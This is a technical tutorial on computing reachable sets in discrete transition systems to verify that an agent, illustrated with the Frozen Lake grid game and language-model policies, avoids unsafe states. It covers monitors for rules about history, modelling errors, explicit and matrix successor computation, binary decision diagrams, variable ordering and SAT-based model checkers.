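# Computing reachable sets in discrete transition systems to verify that an agent stays in safe states

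## Describing the agent, its surroundings and the unsafe states

Reachability analysis finds every state that a system can get into from its starting state. Engineers apply it to circuits, communication protocols, vehicle controllers and software agents, usually to find out whether the system can ever enter a state it must avoid. One test run that reaches such a state proves the system unsafe, but Mitra (2026) notes in *Principles of Safe Autonomy* that checking runs one by one cannot show that no such run exists. Reachability analysis covers all runs at once, and when the number of states is finite, a computer can, at least in principle, complete it.

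The results apply to a model of the system, so the modeller must first specify the model's states, the transitions between them, and which states are unsafe. The computation that follows is mechanical and will not add any transitions the modeller left out.

### States, runs and reachable sets

A transition system consists of a set of states Q, a subset Q₀ of initial states, and a transition relation. The relation contains every pair (q, q′), usually written q → q′, such that q′ can follow q in one step. The system is therefore a directed graph with states as nodes and transitions as arrows. Each state describes the agent and its surroundings together at one moment, normally as a list of values. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) uses a taxi task as a benchmark, in which the list includes the taxi's coordinates, its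 fuel level and whether a passenger is on board.

A run is a sequence of states that starts in an initial state and follows a transition at every step. Mitra's smallest example is a traffic light with three states, green, yellow and red. It starts in green and has the transitions green → yellow, yellow → red and red → green, so it runs forever. When a state has several possible successors, the runs branch, and the analysis has to follow every branch.

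The unsafe set U contains the states that the agent must never enter. A counterexample is a finite run that ends in U. To look for one, or to prove that there is none, the later computations use five kinds of set, where S stands for any set of states:

| Set | Definition | In the traffic light |
|---|---|---|
| Successor set, Post(S) | all q′ such that q → q′ for some q in S | Post({green}) = {yellow} |
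| Predecessor set, Pre(S) | all q such that q → q′ for some q′ in S | Pre({green}) = {red} |
| Exactly-N set | all states in which the system can be after exactly N steps from an initial state | for N = 2: {red} |
| At-most-N set | the union of the exactly-k sets for k from 0 to N | for N = 1: {green, yellow} |
| Reachable set | the union of the exactly-k sets for all k from 0 upwards | {green, yellow, red} |

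In *Model Checking*, Tinelli (2022) defines a state as reachable if a chain of n ≥ 0 transitions leads to it from an initial state, so the initial states are themselves reachable. An exactly-N set contains the states reachable in exactly N transitions, so a state can be in the set for one N, absent for the next, and present again later. For example, green is in the set for N = 0, absent for N = 1 and N = 2, and present again for N = 3. Once a state is in an at-most-N set, it is also in the set for every larger N.

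A system is safe when its reachable set contains no unsafe states, even if unsafe states exist outside that set. This is equivalent to having no counterexample, because a counterexample is a finite run that ends in an unsafe state, and a state is reachable exactly when some finite run ends in it.

Some requirements cannot be expressed as a set U of unsafe states. Mitra's example is a car that must eventually catch up with the car ahead. No finite run violates this requirement, because however long the car has lagged, it may still catch up later. Requirements of this type, called liveness requirements, need other methods.

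### The Frozen Lake model

Frozen Lake is a small grid game in Gymnasium, a software library of practice environments for learning agents. On the standard map, the agent starts in cell 0 and tries to reach the goal in cell 15 without falling into any of the four holes.

| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | 0 (start) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Row 1 | 4 | 5 (hole) | 6 | 7 (hole) |
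| Row 2 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 (hole) |
| Row 3 | 12 (hole) | 13 | 14 | 15 (goal) |

The agent can choose LEFT, DOWN, RIGHT or UP. The ice is slippery, so it moves in the chosen direction with probability 1/3 and in each of the two perpendicular directions with probability 1/3. If a move would take it off the edge, it stays where it is.

The lake is a transition system with Q = {0, …, 15}, Q₀ = {0} and U = {5, 7, 11, 12}. Gymnasium ends the game in a hole or at the goal, so the model has to define what follows those cells. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) makes them absorbing, meaning that each cell's only successor is itself, and the same convention applies here. Gross and colleagues instead add a state, 16, for the time after the game. Both choices avoid states with no successor, which can make some checks pass vacuously.

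The transition relation depends on what the agent does, and a policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. The goal-seeking policy is the one that maximises the chance of reaching the goal:

| Cell | Action | Intended move leads to | Slips lead to | Successors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | LEFT | 0 (wall) | 0 (wall), 4 | {0, 4} |
| 1 | UP | 1 (wall) | 0, 2 | {0, 1, 2} |
| 2 | UP | 2 (wall) | 1, 3 | {1, 2, 3} |
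| 3 | UP | 3 (wall) | 2, 3 (wall) | {2, 3} |
| 4 | LEFT | 4 (wall) | 0, 8 | {0, 4, 8} |
| 6 | LEFT | 5 (hole) | 2, 10 | {2, 5, 10} |
| 8 | UP | 4 | 8 (wall), 9 | {4, 8, 9} |
| 9 | DOWN | 13 | 8, 10 | {8, 10, 13} |
| 10 | LEFT | 9 | 6, 14 | {6, 9, 14} |
| 13 | RIGHT | 14 | 9, 13 (wall) | {9, 13, 14} |
| 14 | DOWN | 14 (wall) | 13, 15 | {13, 14, 15} |

Many of these commands point into a wall or away from the goal. D2L's *Dynamic Programming*, part of an online textbook on deep learning, explains why. When a command points into a wall, the agent stays where it is unless it slips to either side, so LEFT in cell 4 can move it up or down but never right into the hole at 5. Cell 6 is an exception because it has a hole on either side and no command there is safe. LEFT and RIGHT each have a 1/3 chance of moving the agent into a hole, and UP and DOWN each have a 2/3 chance.

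PyCubeAI's *Value iteration on FrozenLake-v0 (Python)* computes an optimal policy for the game without discounting, so a late success counts as much as an early one. That policy matches the table in every cell, with LEFT and RIGHT tied in cell 6. D2L's own policy is computed with discounting and has LEFT in cell 2.

The goal-seeking policy is unsafe. The run 0, 4, 8, 9, 10, 6, 5 is a counterexample, and each of its six steps appears in the table. The policy is unsafe even though it has the best possible chance of reaching the goal. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) reports that chance as 0.822, which leaves a 0.178 chance of not reaching the goal.

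The always-up policy chooses UP in every cell. From cell 0 the successors are {0, 1}, from cell 1 {0, 1, 2}, from cell 2 {1, 2, 3} and from cell 3 {2, 3}. No step leaves the top row, so the reachable set is {0, 1, 2, 3} and the system is safe. The agent never reaches the goal, but this definition of safety does not require it to. Safety depends on the initial states as well as the policy and the map. If the agent started in cell 4, it could slip right into the hole at cell 5 on its first move.

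### Closing the loop

The next state depends on the agent's action, so the surroundings alone do not determine a transition relation. *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (2026) describes the surroundings by a function T that maps each state s and action a to the non-empty set T(s, a) of possible next states. Adding a policy π, which selects the agent's action in each state, determines the transition relation, in which q → q′ holds exactly when q′ is in T(q, π(q)).

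This relation can be built one state at a time, without writing it out for all states in advance. Gross and colleagues start from the initial state, obtain the policy's action there, add the possible successors, and repeat this for each new state. For a language-model policy, they query the language model once in each new state. The resulting transition model omits the parts of the lake that the policy never reaches. They then pass it to Storm, a program that computes the exact probability of reaching a given set of states.

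Of five small language models tested on Frozen Lake, four ended in the water with probability between 0.96 and 0.98. The fifth, Mistral 7B, had probability 0, and its closed-loop model had 4 states and 10 transitions, the same size as the always-up policy's model. A policy trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error) fell in with probability 0.18. Its model had 14 states and 34 transitions, which matches the goal-seeking policy's model if we count the additional state 16. The five language models date from 2025 or earlier. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro built policies using feedback from Storm, and every Frozen Lake run produced a policy within 0.0001 of the optimum.

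Closing the loop takes into account where the policy's choices lead. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) uses the name step-wise verification for a narrower check, which looks for an unsafe action at a given state and ignores what happens later. On the lake, this check can mislead. It finds nothing wrong with the goal-seeking policy in cells 0, 4, 8, 9 and 10, although those cells lead to cell 6 and from there into a hole. It also reports a danger for the always-up policy in cell 4 that an agent starting in cell 0 never meets.

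If the policy is unknown, still changing, or hard to evaluate, the modeller can allow every action, so that the successors of q are the union of T(q, a) over all actions a. On Frozen Lake this makes all 16 cells reachable, including the holes. That result is of little use because it shows only that some choices of action can lead into a hole. But if the unsafe set is unreachable even with every action allowed, the agent will avoid it under any policy.

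*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) analyzes a model of intensive care in both ways. It uses the full model, which allows every treatment, to find the best and worst outcomes that any policy could produce. To see how one trained policy behaves, it restricts the model to the treatments that policy chooses. The full analysis was feasible because the model was small, but larger environments have too many states for it.

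A policy can also allow a set of actions in each state, instead of just one action or all of them. *Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams* (2025) defines policies this way and treats an ordinary policy as the case where every set contains one action. This is useful for the tie in cell 6, where allowing both LEFT and RIGHT gives the successors {2, 5, 7, 10}, so one analysis covers both versions of the goal-seeking policy. *COOL-MC* (2022), which presents the tool used in the sepsis study, uses sets of actions to measure how much a policy depends on one feature of the state. It blurs the feature, lets the policy take several actions in each state, and computes best-case and worst-case bounds.

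Adding actions can only add transitions, so the reachable set never shrinks. A proof of safety for the larger set of actions therefore applies to every policy that chooses only from that set, but a counterexample might not, because it might rely on an action that the real policy never takes.

### Chance, faults and attackers as open choices

The transition relation records which steps are possible but not how likely they are. Gymnasium lets the user raise the chance of the intended move from 1/3 to 3/4, which lowers the chance of each slip to 1/8, without changing the relation. Turning the slipperiness off does change the relation, because it removes transitions.

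Dropping the probabilities makes the model simpler and the verdict stricter. The counterexample 0, 4, 8, 9, 10, 6, 5 has a (1/3)⁶ chance, or 1 in 729, of being the first six moves of a game. The agent can also reach the hole by other routes, which brings the overall chance of falling in to 0.18. If slips were a thousand times rarer, the goal-seeking policy would be far less dangerous, but the verdict would still be "unsafe". Calculating how dangerous the policy is requires the probabilities and a tool such as Storm. In any finite model, the two approaches give the same yes-or-no answer because every finite run has positive probability, so the chance of reaching U is 0 exactly when U is unreachable.

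The same transitions also model an opponent who picks the direction of every slip. This opponent can produce only the runs that chance can, so a safety proof for slippery ice already holds against them. An opponent who can replace the agent's command has more options, so the model needs more transitions. In cell 0 under the always-up policy, for example, such an attacker could send DOWN and move the agent to cell 4, and the top row would no longer be safe.

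A fault can also be described as a set of extra transitions. Shih, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations*, add this set to the transition relation and check safety again. Choosing which faults to add is difficult. Their small manufacturing cell allows 2¹⁰¹ different sets of extra transitions, most of which make no physical sense, such as a machine delivering parts it never received. They therefore had language models propose plausible faults. GPT-5.2 listed 18, and they judged 16 of these physically feasible.

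Uncertainty that is settled before the first step can be represented in the initial states. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* studies a Frozen Lake with seven possible arrangements of two holes each. A state is then a pair of a cell and an arrangement, giving 16 × 7 = 112 states, and Q₀ contains cell 0 paired with each arrangement. The always-up policy is unsafe in this model because one arrangement has a hole in cell 2 and another has a hole in cell 3. The policy is safe in the other five, but a proof of safety has to cover every initial state.

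### Memory, time and rules about history

In a transition system, the set of possible next states depends only on the current state, so anything else that influences the next step has to be part of the state. This condition is enough for reachability, and it is weaker than the Markov property described in MIT's *Markov Decision Processes*, which requires the probabilities of the next states to depend only on the current state and action.

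Suppose an agent follows the always-up policy for its first ten moves and the goal-seeking policy after that. Its successors from cell 0 are {0, 1} during the first ten moves and {0, 4} afterwards, so determining them takes both the cell number and a move counter. The counter can stop at ten because the policy stays the same from then on, which gives 16 × 11 = 176 states. A language-model agent needs larger additions to its state. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) lists task state, memory and the history of tool calls as parts of the state.

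The state needs to include time only when time affects behaviour or appears in the requirement. Gymnasium ends a game on this map after 100 steps, so a model with that limit needs a counter from 0 to 100, which gives 1,616 pairs of cell and count. Leaving the limit out gives an over-approximation, a model that contains every real behaviour and possibly some that cannot occur, so a safety proof for it also covers the game with the limit. This simplification fails when the agent's choices depend on the time left. D2L explains that with few steps left, a long safe detour may no longer be worth taking, so the best action depends on the time as well as the cell. *Inspect Markov Decision Processes* describes a library that automates the conversion by offering, for every task with a fixed episode length, a version whose states include the time within the episode. Mitra adds a timer to a model of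 emergency braking because the proof needs a bound on how long braking can last, even though the timer doesn't change the car's behaviour.

Rules about history look at first as if they did not fit the scheme. "Never send a message before a person has approved it" forbids no single situation. A finished message sitting in the outbox is harmless in itself, and whether sending it breaks the rule depends on what happened earlier. The remedy is a monitor, a small automaton that runs alongside the system, follows its actions and keeps just enough of the past to apply the rule:

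| Monitor state | After "approve" | After "edit" | After "send" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Approved | Waiting | Error |
| Approved | Approved | Waiting | Approved |
| Error | Error | Error | Error |

The monitor starts in "Waiting". A state of the combined system is a pair of a system state and a monitor state, and each action updates both. The unsafe set contains all pairs whose monitor state is "Error", so checking the rule about the past again means checking whether any unsafe state is reachable. Shih and colleagues check their safety properties this way, with a single error state that the monitor can never leave. Adding the monitor increases the number of states moderately, by at most a factor of three in this case.

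Writing the table also requires decisions that the English sentence leaves open. Here an edit cancels an earlier approval, and one approval covers any number of sendings of the same text. Requiring a new approval for each sending would mean changing the entry for "send" in the row "Approved" to "Waiting". Every entry in the table must be filled. When two automata move together on shared actions, a missing entry in one blocks the action in both, so a monitor with no entry for "send" in "Waiting" would remove the forbidden action from the model, and the check could not detect it.

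These simple monitors can check any rule that a finite run can break, provided the monitor needs only finitely many states. More general requirements, including liveness, need automata that accept infinite runs. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* outlines the standard method, which translates the negation of the requirement into such an automaton, combines it with the system, and searches for a cycle that violates the requirement when repeated forever.

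### Two modelling errors and their symptoms

If the model omits a transition, the analysis can classify an unsafe policy as safe. Under the goal-seeking policy, only one of the 31 entries in the successor table leads into a hole, the step from cell 6 to cell 5. Without that entry, the analysis proves the policy safe. The computation is correct for the incomplete model, and nothing in the output shows that a transition is missing.

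A more natural way to make this mistake is to forget that the ice is slippery. D2L computes the shortest route on ice without slips, which goes through cells 0, 4, 8, 9, 13, 14 and 15. Its six moves pass beside several holes but enter none. The policy is therefore safe in a model without slips, but when slips are included it ends in a hole in 96 per cent of games. About a third of those falls start from cell 1, which is not on the planned route.

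One of the two engineering cases Shih and colleagues give is a manufacturing cell in which a controller keeps a one-place buffer from overflowing. The proof holds for a model in which unloading always works. If the model also includes a transition in which the unloading command goes through but the part stays in the buffer, the controller treats the buffer as empty and lets in another part, causing an overflow.

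The other case is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. The modelled operator chooses a beam, confirms the choice and fires. With this operator, the machine satisfies its safety rule that X-rays fire only when the turntable is in the right position. Adding one transition breaks the rule. In that transition, the operator selects the electron beam by mistake and stays at the selection step, free to choose again. According to Shih and colleagues, this captures the fault behind the real accidents. Pressing the confirmation key several times does not break the rule in their model.

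The verdict does not show whether the model is missing a transition, so evidence of one has to come from outside the model, such as a log from the real system or a simulator. If the log contains even one step q → q′ that is not in the transition relation, or one state outside the reachable set, the model is wrong. A log with no such entries is only weak evidence that the model is complete, since the missing step may be rare.

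Leaving out a state variable merges situations that differ. If a modeller records only the agent's column on the lake, cell 1, which is harmless, and cell 5, which is a hole, both become "column 1". The always-up policy can enter column 1 on its first move, so it now seems unsafe, although the agent never leaves the top row. Tinelli gives an example of two transition systems that have the same description in terms of one variable x but satisfy different requirements. One of them has two distinct states in which x = 1, and no formula about x can distinguish them. Adding a variable whose value differs between those two states fixes the problem.

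A merged state can lead to false alarms or false safety, depending on how the modeller defines it. If it has the successors of all the situations it stands for, and counts as unsafe whenever one of them is, the model is an over-approximation. Safety proofs remain valid, but the analysis can raise false alarms, because a counterexample may begin in one situation and continue in another, which cannot happen in the real system. If the modeller includes the successors of only one situation, the analysis can miss violations and wrongly report that the agent is safe. In the message example, a state "text finished" that does not record approval can cause either error. The analysis will reject an agent that always asks first if the model counts every message sent from that state as a violation, and will accept an agent that never asks if the model counts every such message as approved.

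The modeller can also find this error in logs. If the same recorded state and action have one set of outcomes after one history and a different set after another, even over many repetitions, the state is missing something that matters. Adding variables can fix this, but each one multiplies the number of states by the number of its values. If a variable has infinitely many values, as speed and distance do, the modeller must first divide its range into finitely many cells, which deliberately merges some situations again.

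## Computing the states reachable in one step

Reachability analysis repeatedly computes Post(S), the set of successors of the states in a set S. A program can do this by looking up the successors of each state, by multiplying a vector by a matrix, or by manipulating formulas. All three methods give the same set, but they store sets and transitions differently, which affects how large a system they can handle. The example below uses S = {0, 4} on the lake under the goal-seeking policy, for which Post(S) = {0, 4, 8}.

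### Looking up each state's successors

The explicit method goes through the states of S one at a time and adds each state's successors to the result, skipping any already there. Cell 0 has the successors 0 and 4, and cell 4 has 0, 4 and 8, so the method processes five entries, drops two duplicates and returns {0, 4, 8}.

Dropping duplicates matters most when the program repeats the step. Most cells on the lake have three successors, so a list that kept duplicates would roughly triple in length at every step, even though there are only 16 cells. Programs usually keep the result in a hash table, which can check whether an item is present in about the same time no matter how many items it holds.

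The work is proportional to the number of transitions that leave S. Under the goal-seeking policy, no cell has more than three successors, so a set of k cells needs at most 3k checks. The method does not need a complete transition relation, because any program that computes successors, such as a simulator, can supply them. Gross and colleagues use it this way, querying a language model once in each new state. The method suits systems that have few reachable states or whose transitions follow no regular pattern.

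### Multiplying by a Boolean matrix

The transition relation can also take the form of a matrix T with one row and one column per state. The entry Tᵢⱼ is 1 if state j can follow state i, and 0 otherwise. A set S becomes a row vector v with vᵢ = 1 for each state i in S. Multiplying v by T gives Post(S), provided that AND replaces multiplication and OR replaces addition:

(vT)ⱼ = OR over all i of (vᵢ AND Tᵢⱼ)

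For S = {0, 4}, only the rows for cells 0 and 4 contribute, because v is 0 everywhere else:

| | Column 0 | Column 4 | Column 8 | Other columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0 of T | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 4 of T | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| OR of the two rows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The result has a 1 for cells 0, 4 and 8. With ordinary addition, these entries would have been 2, 2 and 1, the number of cells in S that lead to each successor. If the matrix and the vector contain probabilities, ordinary multiplication and addition give the probability of being in each cell after the step.

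The lake's matrix has 256 entries, of which 36 are 1. Each row has 16 bits and fits into one machine word, so a processor can compute Post({0, 4}) with a single OR instruction. However, a matrix for n states needs n² bits of memory. That is half a gibibyte for 65,536 states and 128 gibibytes for about a million, and nearly all the entries are zeros if each state has only a few successors. Storing only the 1s solves this but turns the matrix back into a successor table. Full matrices therefore suit small systems in which each state has many successors.

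### State explosion

Both methods use memory or time on individual states. An n-bit state has 2ⁿ possible values, so each additional bit doubles the number of possible states. Four bits are enough for the 16 cells of one lake. Ten agents, each on its own lake, need 40 bits and have 16¹⁰ joint states, or about 1.1 trillion.

Researchers call this growth state explosion. Burch, Clarke and colleagues (1992), in *Symbolic Model Checking*, attribute it to components that run at the same time, because the number of joint states can grow exponentially with the number of components. They estimated that the explicit methods of the time could handle at most 10⁸ reachable states. Computers now have much more memory, but a tenfold increase makes room for only three more bits of state. Morard and Buchs (2026), in *Symbolic Model Checking using Intervals of Vectors*, expect the problem to persist as models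 become more sophisticated.

A large set can still have a short description. "Every agent is in the top row of its lake" covers 4¹⁰ joint states, more than a million, but can be written as 20 conditions, each requiring one bit to be 0. Symbolic methods compute with such descriptions instead of listing the states.

### Sets and transitions as formulas

On the lake, four bits encode a cell. Bits a and b give the row and bits c and d give the column, so the cell number is 8a + 4b + 2c + d. Cell 4, for example, is 0100. A formula over these bits represents the set of cells for which it is true. The set S = {0, 4} consists of the cells in column 0 whose row is 0 or 1, so its formula is

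S = ¬a ∧ ¬c ∧ ¬d

where ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". Bit b is absent because the cell is in S whether b is 0 or 1.

The transition relation involves two cells, so its formula T(x, x′) needs eight bits: x = (a, b, c, d) for the current cell and x′ = (a′, b′, c′, d′) for the next one. It is true for exactly the 36 pairs in which the second cell can follow the first. McMillan (1992), in *Symbolic Model Checking*, a doctoral thesis, gives the formula for the successor set:

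Post(S)(x′) = ∃x. S(x) ∧ T(x, x′)

In words, x′ is a successor if some x in S has a transition to x′. This combination of an "and" with the elimination of variables is called the relational product.

The computation starts with S ∧ T, which keeps only the transitions out of cells 0 and 4. Cell 0 (b = 0) leads to cells 0 and 4, which are the cells with ¬a′ ∧ ¬c′ ∧ ¬d′. Cell 4 (b = 1) leads to cells 0, 4 and 8, which make up column 0 without row 3, or ¬c′ ∧ ¬d′ ∧ ¬(a′ ∧ b′). Together, with ∨ for "or":

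S ∧ T = ¬a ∧ ¬c ∧ ¬d ∧ ¬c′ ∧ ¬d′ ∧ [(¬b ∧ ¬a′) ∨ (b ∧ ¬(a′ ∧ b′))]

Next, the program eliminates the four bits of the current cell. To eliminate a bit, it sets the bit to 0 in one copy of the formula and to 1 in another, and joins the copies with "or". For a, c and d, the copy with 1 is false, so these bits simply disappear. For b, the two copies contain ¬a′ and ¬(a′ ∧ b′). The first implies the second, so joining them gives ¬(a′ ∧ b′). After renaming the primed bits to unprimed ones, the result is

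Post(S) = ¬c ∧ ¬d ∧ ¬(a ∧ b)

This is column 0 without row 3, which is {0, 4, 8} again.

Sets can have symbolic descriptions other than formulas over bits. Morard and Buchs work with Petri nets, models in which tokens move between places and a state is a list of token counts. They describe a set by lower limits that each of its states must meet and upper limits that none may reach. For two places, the lower limit (2, 0) with no upper limit covers infinitely many states. If a step adds a token to the first place in each of these states, the program only has to change the lower limit to (3, 0).

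### Binary decision diagrams

A program that computes with formulas must keep them short and detect when two describe the same set. Binary decision diagrams, which Randal Bryant put into their standard form in 1986, help with both.

Such a diagram starts out as a decision tree. To decide whether a cell belongs to {0, 4, 8}, the tree tests a, b, c and d in that order and branches at each test. It has 15 decision nodes and 16 leaves, one leaf for each cell. Two simplifications then shrink it. The program merges identical subtrees into one, and it removes any node whose two branches lead to the same place. Four decision nodes remain:

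| Node | If the bit is 0 | If the bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| a (start) | go to c | go to b |
| b | go to c | not in the set |
| c | go to d | not in the set |
| d | in the set | not in the set |

For cell 4 (0100), the path goes from a to c to d and ends at "in the set". It skips b because rows 0 and 1 are treated alike. For cell 12 (1100), the path goes from a to b and ends at "not in the set".

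Bryant proved that, for a fixed variable order, each set has exactly one fully simplified diagram. Two sets are therefore equal exactly when their diagrams are the same, and a program that stores each diagram only once can check this by comparing two memory addresses. This check is useful later for detecting when a further step adds no new states.

To compute the "and" of two diagrams, the program works down from the top. It combines the two branches for 0, then the two branches for 1, and joins the results under a new node. It also records every pair of nodes that it has already combined, so it never handles a pair twice. The number of pairs is at most the product of the two diagram sizes. Czerner, Esparza and Winslow (2026), in *iSMC*, list the costs for a current program, where |f| is the number of nodes in diagram f:

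| Operation | Cost at most proportional to |
|---|---|
| Check whether f and g are equal | constant |
| Rename a variable in f | \|f\| |
| f "and" g, f "or" g | \|f\| · \|g\| |
| Eliminate one variable from f | \|f\|² |

The time these operations take does not depend directly on the number of states. But a successor computation has to eliminate many variables, and each elimination can enlarge the diagram for the next one. In the worst case, the whole relational product takes exponential time. McMillan reduces the time in typical cases by performing the "and" and the eliminations in a single pass, so the program never has to build the full diagram for S ∧ T with its two copies of every bit.

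### Variable order

The order in which a diagram tests its variables can change its size enormously. One example is the relation "nothing changes", in which each of n bits keeps its value. Many models include this relation for some of their components, because when one component moves, the others often stay the same.

Suppose the diagram tests each bit next to its primed copy, in the order x₁, x₁′, x₂, x₂′ and so on. After each pair, the only thing that matters is whether all pairs so far have matched. Three nodes per bit are enough, or 3n in total. If the diagram tests all the current bits first and all the next bits afterwards, it needs a separate branch for every combination of current bits, because each one requires different next bits. The total is then 3 · 2ⁿ − 3 nodes:

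| Bits | Paired order | Separate order |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 nodes | 45 nodes |
| 20 | 60 nodes | 3,145,725 nodes |

Sølvsten and van de Pol (2025), in *Symbolic Model Checking in External Memory*, point out another advantage of the paired order. Renaming the primed bits at the end of a step does not change the order of the variables, so the diagram keeps its shape and only the labels change.

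A good order generally keeps related variables close together. If ten agents move independently on ten lakes and the diagram tests the bits lake by lake, the diagram for the joint transition relation has exactly ten times as many nodes as that for one lake, even though the number of states rises from 16 to 1.1 trillion.

McMillan proves a more general result for circuits. Suppose the parts of a circuit with n inputs stand in a line, and any cut through the line crosses at most f wires running forwards and r wires running backwards. Then some variable order gives a diagram with at most n · 2^(f · 2^r) nodes. With two forward wires and no backward wires, the bound is 4n. Each added backward wire squares the factor multiplying n, so the bound grows to 16n, 256n and then 65,536n. A similar bound holds for transition relations, so systems whose parts exchange little information with their neighbours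 have small diagrams.

For some functions, no order works well. McMillan gives the example of testing whether one binary number is a copy of another rotated by an arbitrary amount. Any order that keeps the matching bits together for one amount separates them for another. Burch and colleagues cite Bryant's proof that multiplier circuits have no efficient diagrams either.

### Splitting the transition relation

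Even with a good order, the diagram for the whole transition relation may be too large to build. The manual for NuSMV, a widely used model checker (a program that checks models against requirements), describes in *Partitioning of the model* how to keep the relation as a list of smaller diagrams instead. The method depends on whether the components take turns or move together.

If the components take turns, each transition belongs to one component, and the relation T is T₁ ∨ T₂ ∨ …, with one part per component. A state is a successor under T if it is a successor under at least one part, so the program can compute each part's successors separately and take the union. The calculation for {0, 4} above did this with one part for each cell of the lake, and needed only the parts for cells 0 and 4.

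If the components all move at once, every step must satisfy all the parts, so the relation is T₁ ∧ T₂ ∧ … . Computing the successors for each part separately and intersecting the results can give too many states, because a state may be a successor of one state in S under T₁ and of a different state in S under T₂. The program therefore has to conjoin the parts with S one at a time, but it can eliminate each current bit as soon as no remaining part contains it.

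Consider an agent that remembers its last four observations, each of them one bit, with m₁ the newest. At each step every observation moves back one place, and a new one, which may be 0 or 1, enters at the front:

T = (m₂′ = m₁) ∧ (m₃′ = m₂) ∧ (m₄′ = m₃)

Building S ∧ T in one piece can produce a formula with seven variables. The program can instead combine S with the first part and eliminate m₁ immediately, since neither of the other parts contains it. It then adds the second part, eliminates m₂, and continues in this way, so no intermediate formula has more than five variables. For a memory of 100 observations, the maximum is 101 variables, compared with 199 in one piece. One more variable can double the size of a diagram, so this reduction can determine whether the computation fits in the computer's memory.

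The program has to keep a bit until it has added the last part that contains it, so the order of the parts also matters. NuSMV offers heuristics for grouping and ordering them.

Splitting the transition relation limits its size but not the size of the state sets. McMillan tested this on a ring of circuit cells that pass around a token giving its holder sole use of a shared resource. In one model, any number of gates could switch at the same moment, and the relation was a single diagram. In the other, one gate switched at a time, and McMillan split the relation by gate. The single diagram ran out of memory beyond 7 cells, while the split version reached 10. However, the largest diagram for a set of reached states grew in proportion to the number of cells when gates could switch together, and to the square of that number when they switched one at a time. McMillan explains this with a group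 of components that all start at 0. If only one can change at a time, the states reached after k steps are those with at most k ones, so the diagram needs extra nodes to count the ones. If all can change together, every combination is possible after one step, so the diagram doesn't need those nodes.

### What the method achieved in the 1990s

*Symbolic model checking: 10^20 states and beyond* (Burch, Clarke and colleagues, 1990) presented a general method for using decision diagrams to verify systems. In 2010 it won a Test-of-Time award from the conference where it had appeared.

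The 1992 version gives detailed results for a small processor pipeline that reads two numbers from a set of four registers, combines them by addition or exclusive-or (a bitwise comparison), and writes the result back. Burch and colleagues checked that the correct result arrived in the correct register, for registers of 1 to 12 bits. With 12 bits, the pipeline has about 1.5 × 10²⁹ reachable states. Listing them at a billion per second would take nearly five trillion years.

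The diagram for the transition relation of the 8-bit exclusive-or pipeline had 42,000 nodes, and the check ran for about 22 minutes on a Sun workstation of the time. The diagram's size grew linearly with the number of bits per register, and the running time grew polynomially. Burch and colleagues attribute these growth rates to their variable order, which groups the variables for the same bit position together. Only a few control signals and the addition's carry bit pass from one group to the next. They add that a multiplication instruction would quickly have made the diagrams unmanageable.

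McMillan applied the method to the protocol that keeps the processors' copies of shared data consistent in the Encore Gigamax, a commercial computer. Within minutes, the check found errors that simulation had missed because they arose only after long, unlikely sequences of events. A few years later, Clarke, McMillan and colleagues reported in *Symbolic Model Checking* that they had exhaustively searched up to 10³⁰ states in minutes, and more than 10¹²⁰ states with special techniques.

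These results depended as much on the regularity of the systems as on the power of the method. The ten independent lakes have a trillion states but are barely harder to handle than one lake, whereas the method can fail on a multiplier with far fewer states.

### Small sets with large successor sets

The diagram for Post(S) can be large even when the diagrams for S and T are small. For example, a panel has 16 columns, each with an upper and a lower switch, and a pointer to one of the columns. S contains the states in which both switches in the pointer's column are on. The step moves the pointer back to the first column and leaves the switches unchanged.

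If the diagrams test the pointer first, then all the upper switches and then all the lower ones, with each bit next to its primed copy, the diagram for S needs 47 nodes and the one for T needs 100. After the step, some column still has both switches on, but the pointer no longer identifies which column. The diagram for Post(S) therefore has to distinguish every combination of upper switches before it tests the lower ones, and needs 131,074 nodes.

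Testing the switches column by column instead reduces the diagram for Post(S) to 36 nodes, but a better order is not always available. McMillan shows that any method that could quickly eliminate many variables from every diagram would also solve 3-SAT quickly. 3-SAT is the problem of finding values that satisfy a list of conditions on three variables each, and most computer scientists believe that no fast general method for it exists. Even for a simple circuit, the diagram of reachable states can be large under every variable order. This happens when a circuit stores a number and then rotates a second copy one bit at a time, so that each reachable state pairs the number with a rotation of it.

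### Decision diagrams and SAT solvers today

The main alternative to decision diagrams is a SAT solver, a program that finds values that make a Boolean formula true or proves that none exist. SAT-based model checkers can often determine whether an unsafe state is reachable without building the reachable set.

For that question, the winner of the most recent large comparison of hardware checkers was rIC3, which relies on SAT solvers throughout. *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025* (Preiner, Froleyks and Biere, 2025) reports results on the 330 safety problems left after removing those that every participant could solve within ten seconds. Each program had one hour, 16 processor cores and 120 gigabytes of memory per problem. rIC3 solved 274 of them, proving 175 safe and finding counterexamples for the other 99.

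Decision diagrams remain competitive for computing the whole reachable set. The Model Checking Contest, which tests programs on Petri nets, has a category for this task. The 2024 winner listed decision diagrams among its techniques, along with explicit enumeration and methods that first shrink the model. *Model Checking Contest, Results for 2026* (Kordon, Dal Zilio and colleagues, 2026) still includes the category. Sølvsten and van de Pol name other current uses, including probabilistic models, multi-agent systems, network configurations and circuits. The two contests differ in their problems and in the questions that programs must answer, so their results do not show which technique is better overall.

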